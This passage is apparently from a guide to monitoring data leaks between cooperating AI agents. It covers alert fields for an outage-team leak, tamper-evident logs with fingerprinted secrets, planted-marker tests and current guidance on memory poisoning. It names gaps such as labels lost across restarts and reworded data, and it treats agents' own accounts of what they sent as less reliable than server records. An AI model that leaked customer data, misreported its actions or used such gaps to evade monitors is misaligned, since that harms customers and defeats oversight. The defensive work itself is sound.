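A reviewer needs to see the whole path, because the final call may look ordinary. An alert for the original outage leak could contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Customer database, with the query and its time |
| Store | notes.txt, with the version that the second agent read |
| Writing agent | Records agent |
| Reading agent | Publishing agent |
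| Sink | Post to the status page, which an outside firm hosts |
| Rule broken | Customer data may not go to a public destination |
| Strength of evidence | Exact match for twelve email addresses |
| Response so far | Post held |

The strength of the evidence matters because a label shows only that the agent may have used the data, while an exact match is much better evidence that the post contains that data.

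Alerts and logs can also leak secrets. Hegelich and colleagues' log replaces each secret it recognises with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the secret and a key. Investigators can tell that two entries involve the same password without seeing it. The fingerprints also depend on a value specific to the session, so the same password would probably get a different fingerprint in a later session, which would make fingerprints less useful for tracing delayed leaks.

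The log also has two levels of access. Monitoring staff can see the time, agent and type of each event, while file paths and other details are encrypted under a separate key stored outside the workspace, so an agent that obtains the log can't use it as a guide to the system's files and defences. Each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, which makes later changes detectable.

### Testing with planted markers

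An operator can test the whole arrangement by planting harmless information and checking where it goes. For the outage team, this could be an invented customer with a unique name, account number and email address:

1. Add the customer to a test copy of the database, and replace the status page and other outside services with test versions that record what they receive.
2. Give the agents ordinary tasks that involve the customer's account, without telling them about the test.
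3. Search for the marker in messages, files, memory entries, logs and outgoing calls.
4. Compare each appearance with the policy, and check whether the right alert appeared with the correct source, store, agents and sink.
5. Delete the marker from every store, including memory entries that agents created during the test.

The tests should include data that agents will probably reword, such as a made-up reason for the customer's complaint, and a person has to read some of the results to find the reworded version. Some tests should also put a new session or a restart between the write and the read, because labels can get lost there.

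The test should also include other markers that the system is supposed to let through, since otherwise a system that blocks everything would get a perfect score. Ma and colleagues planted harmless facts alongside their attacks and checked that the agent could still use them later. They also took the list of recipients from the test mail server's records, which is safer than relying on the agent's report of what it sent.

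A small test gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the detector catches all of 50 planted leaks, its true recall for similar leaks could still be as low as 93%. The operator should repeat the test after changing any agent's permissions or changing a model, because leak rates vary widely between models.

### What current guidance asks for

OWASP's list, published in December 2025, includes two other risks that bear on shared stores: memory and context poisoning, and insecure communication between agents. The security company Aikido summarises the recommended measures against poisoned memory as dividing memory into segments, filtering content before it enters, tracking where it came from and removing suspicious entries after a set time. Aikido counts leaks of context between customers of the same service as an example of memory and context poisoning.

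In the Help Net Security interview, Cisco's Idan Habler similarly advises companies to manage agent memory as strictly as passwords and identities, with expiry dates and explicit authorisation. He also recommends scanning data as it passes between agents and quickly quarantining corrupted entries. NIST's 2026 document on agent security is a request for information, so it doesn't set requirements.

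Most of this advice is about keeping bad content out of memory, and only some of it also helps prevent leaks of secrets. Separate segments and records of origin help with both, while a filter for malicious text doesn't stop a careless leak. An expiry date limits how long another agent can find customer details in notes.txt, but it doesn't remove copies elsewhere.
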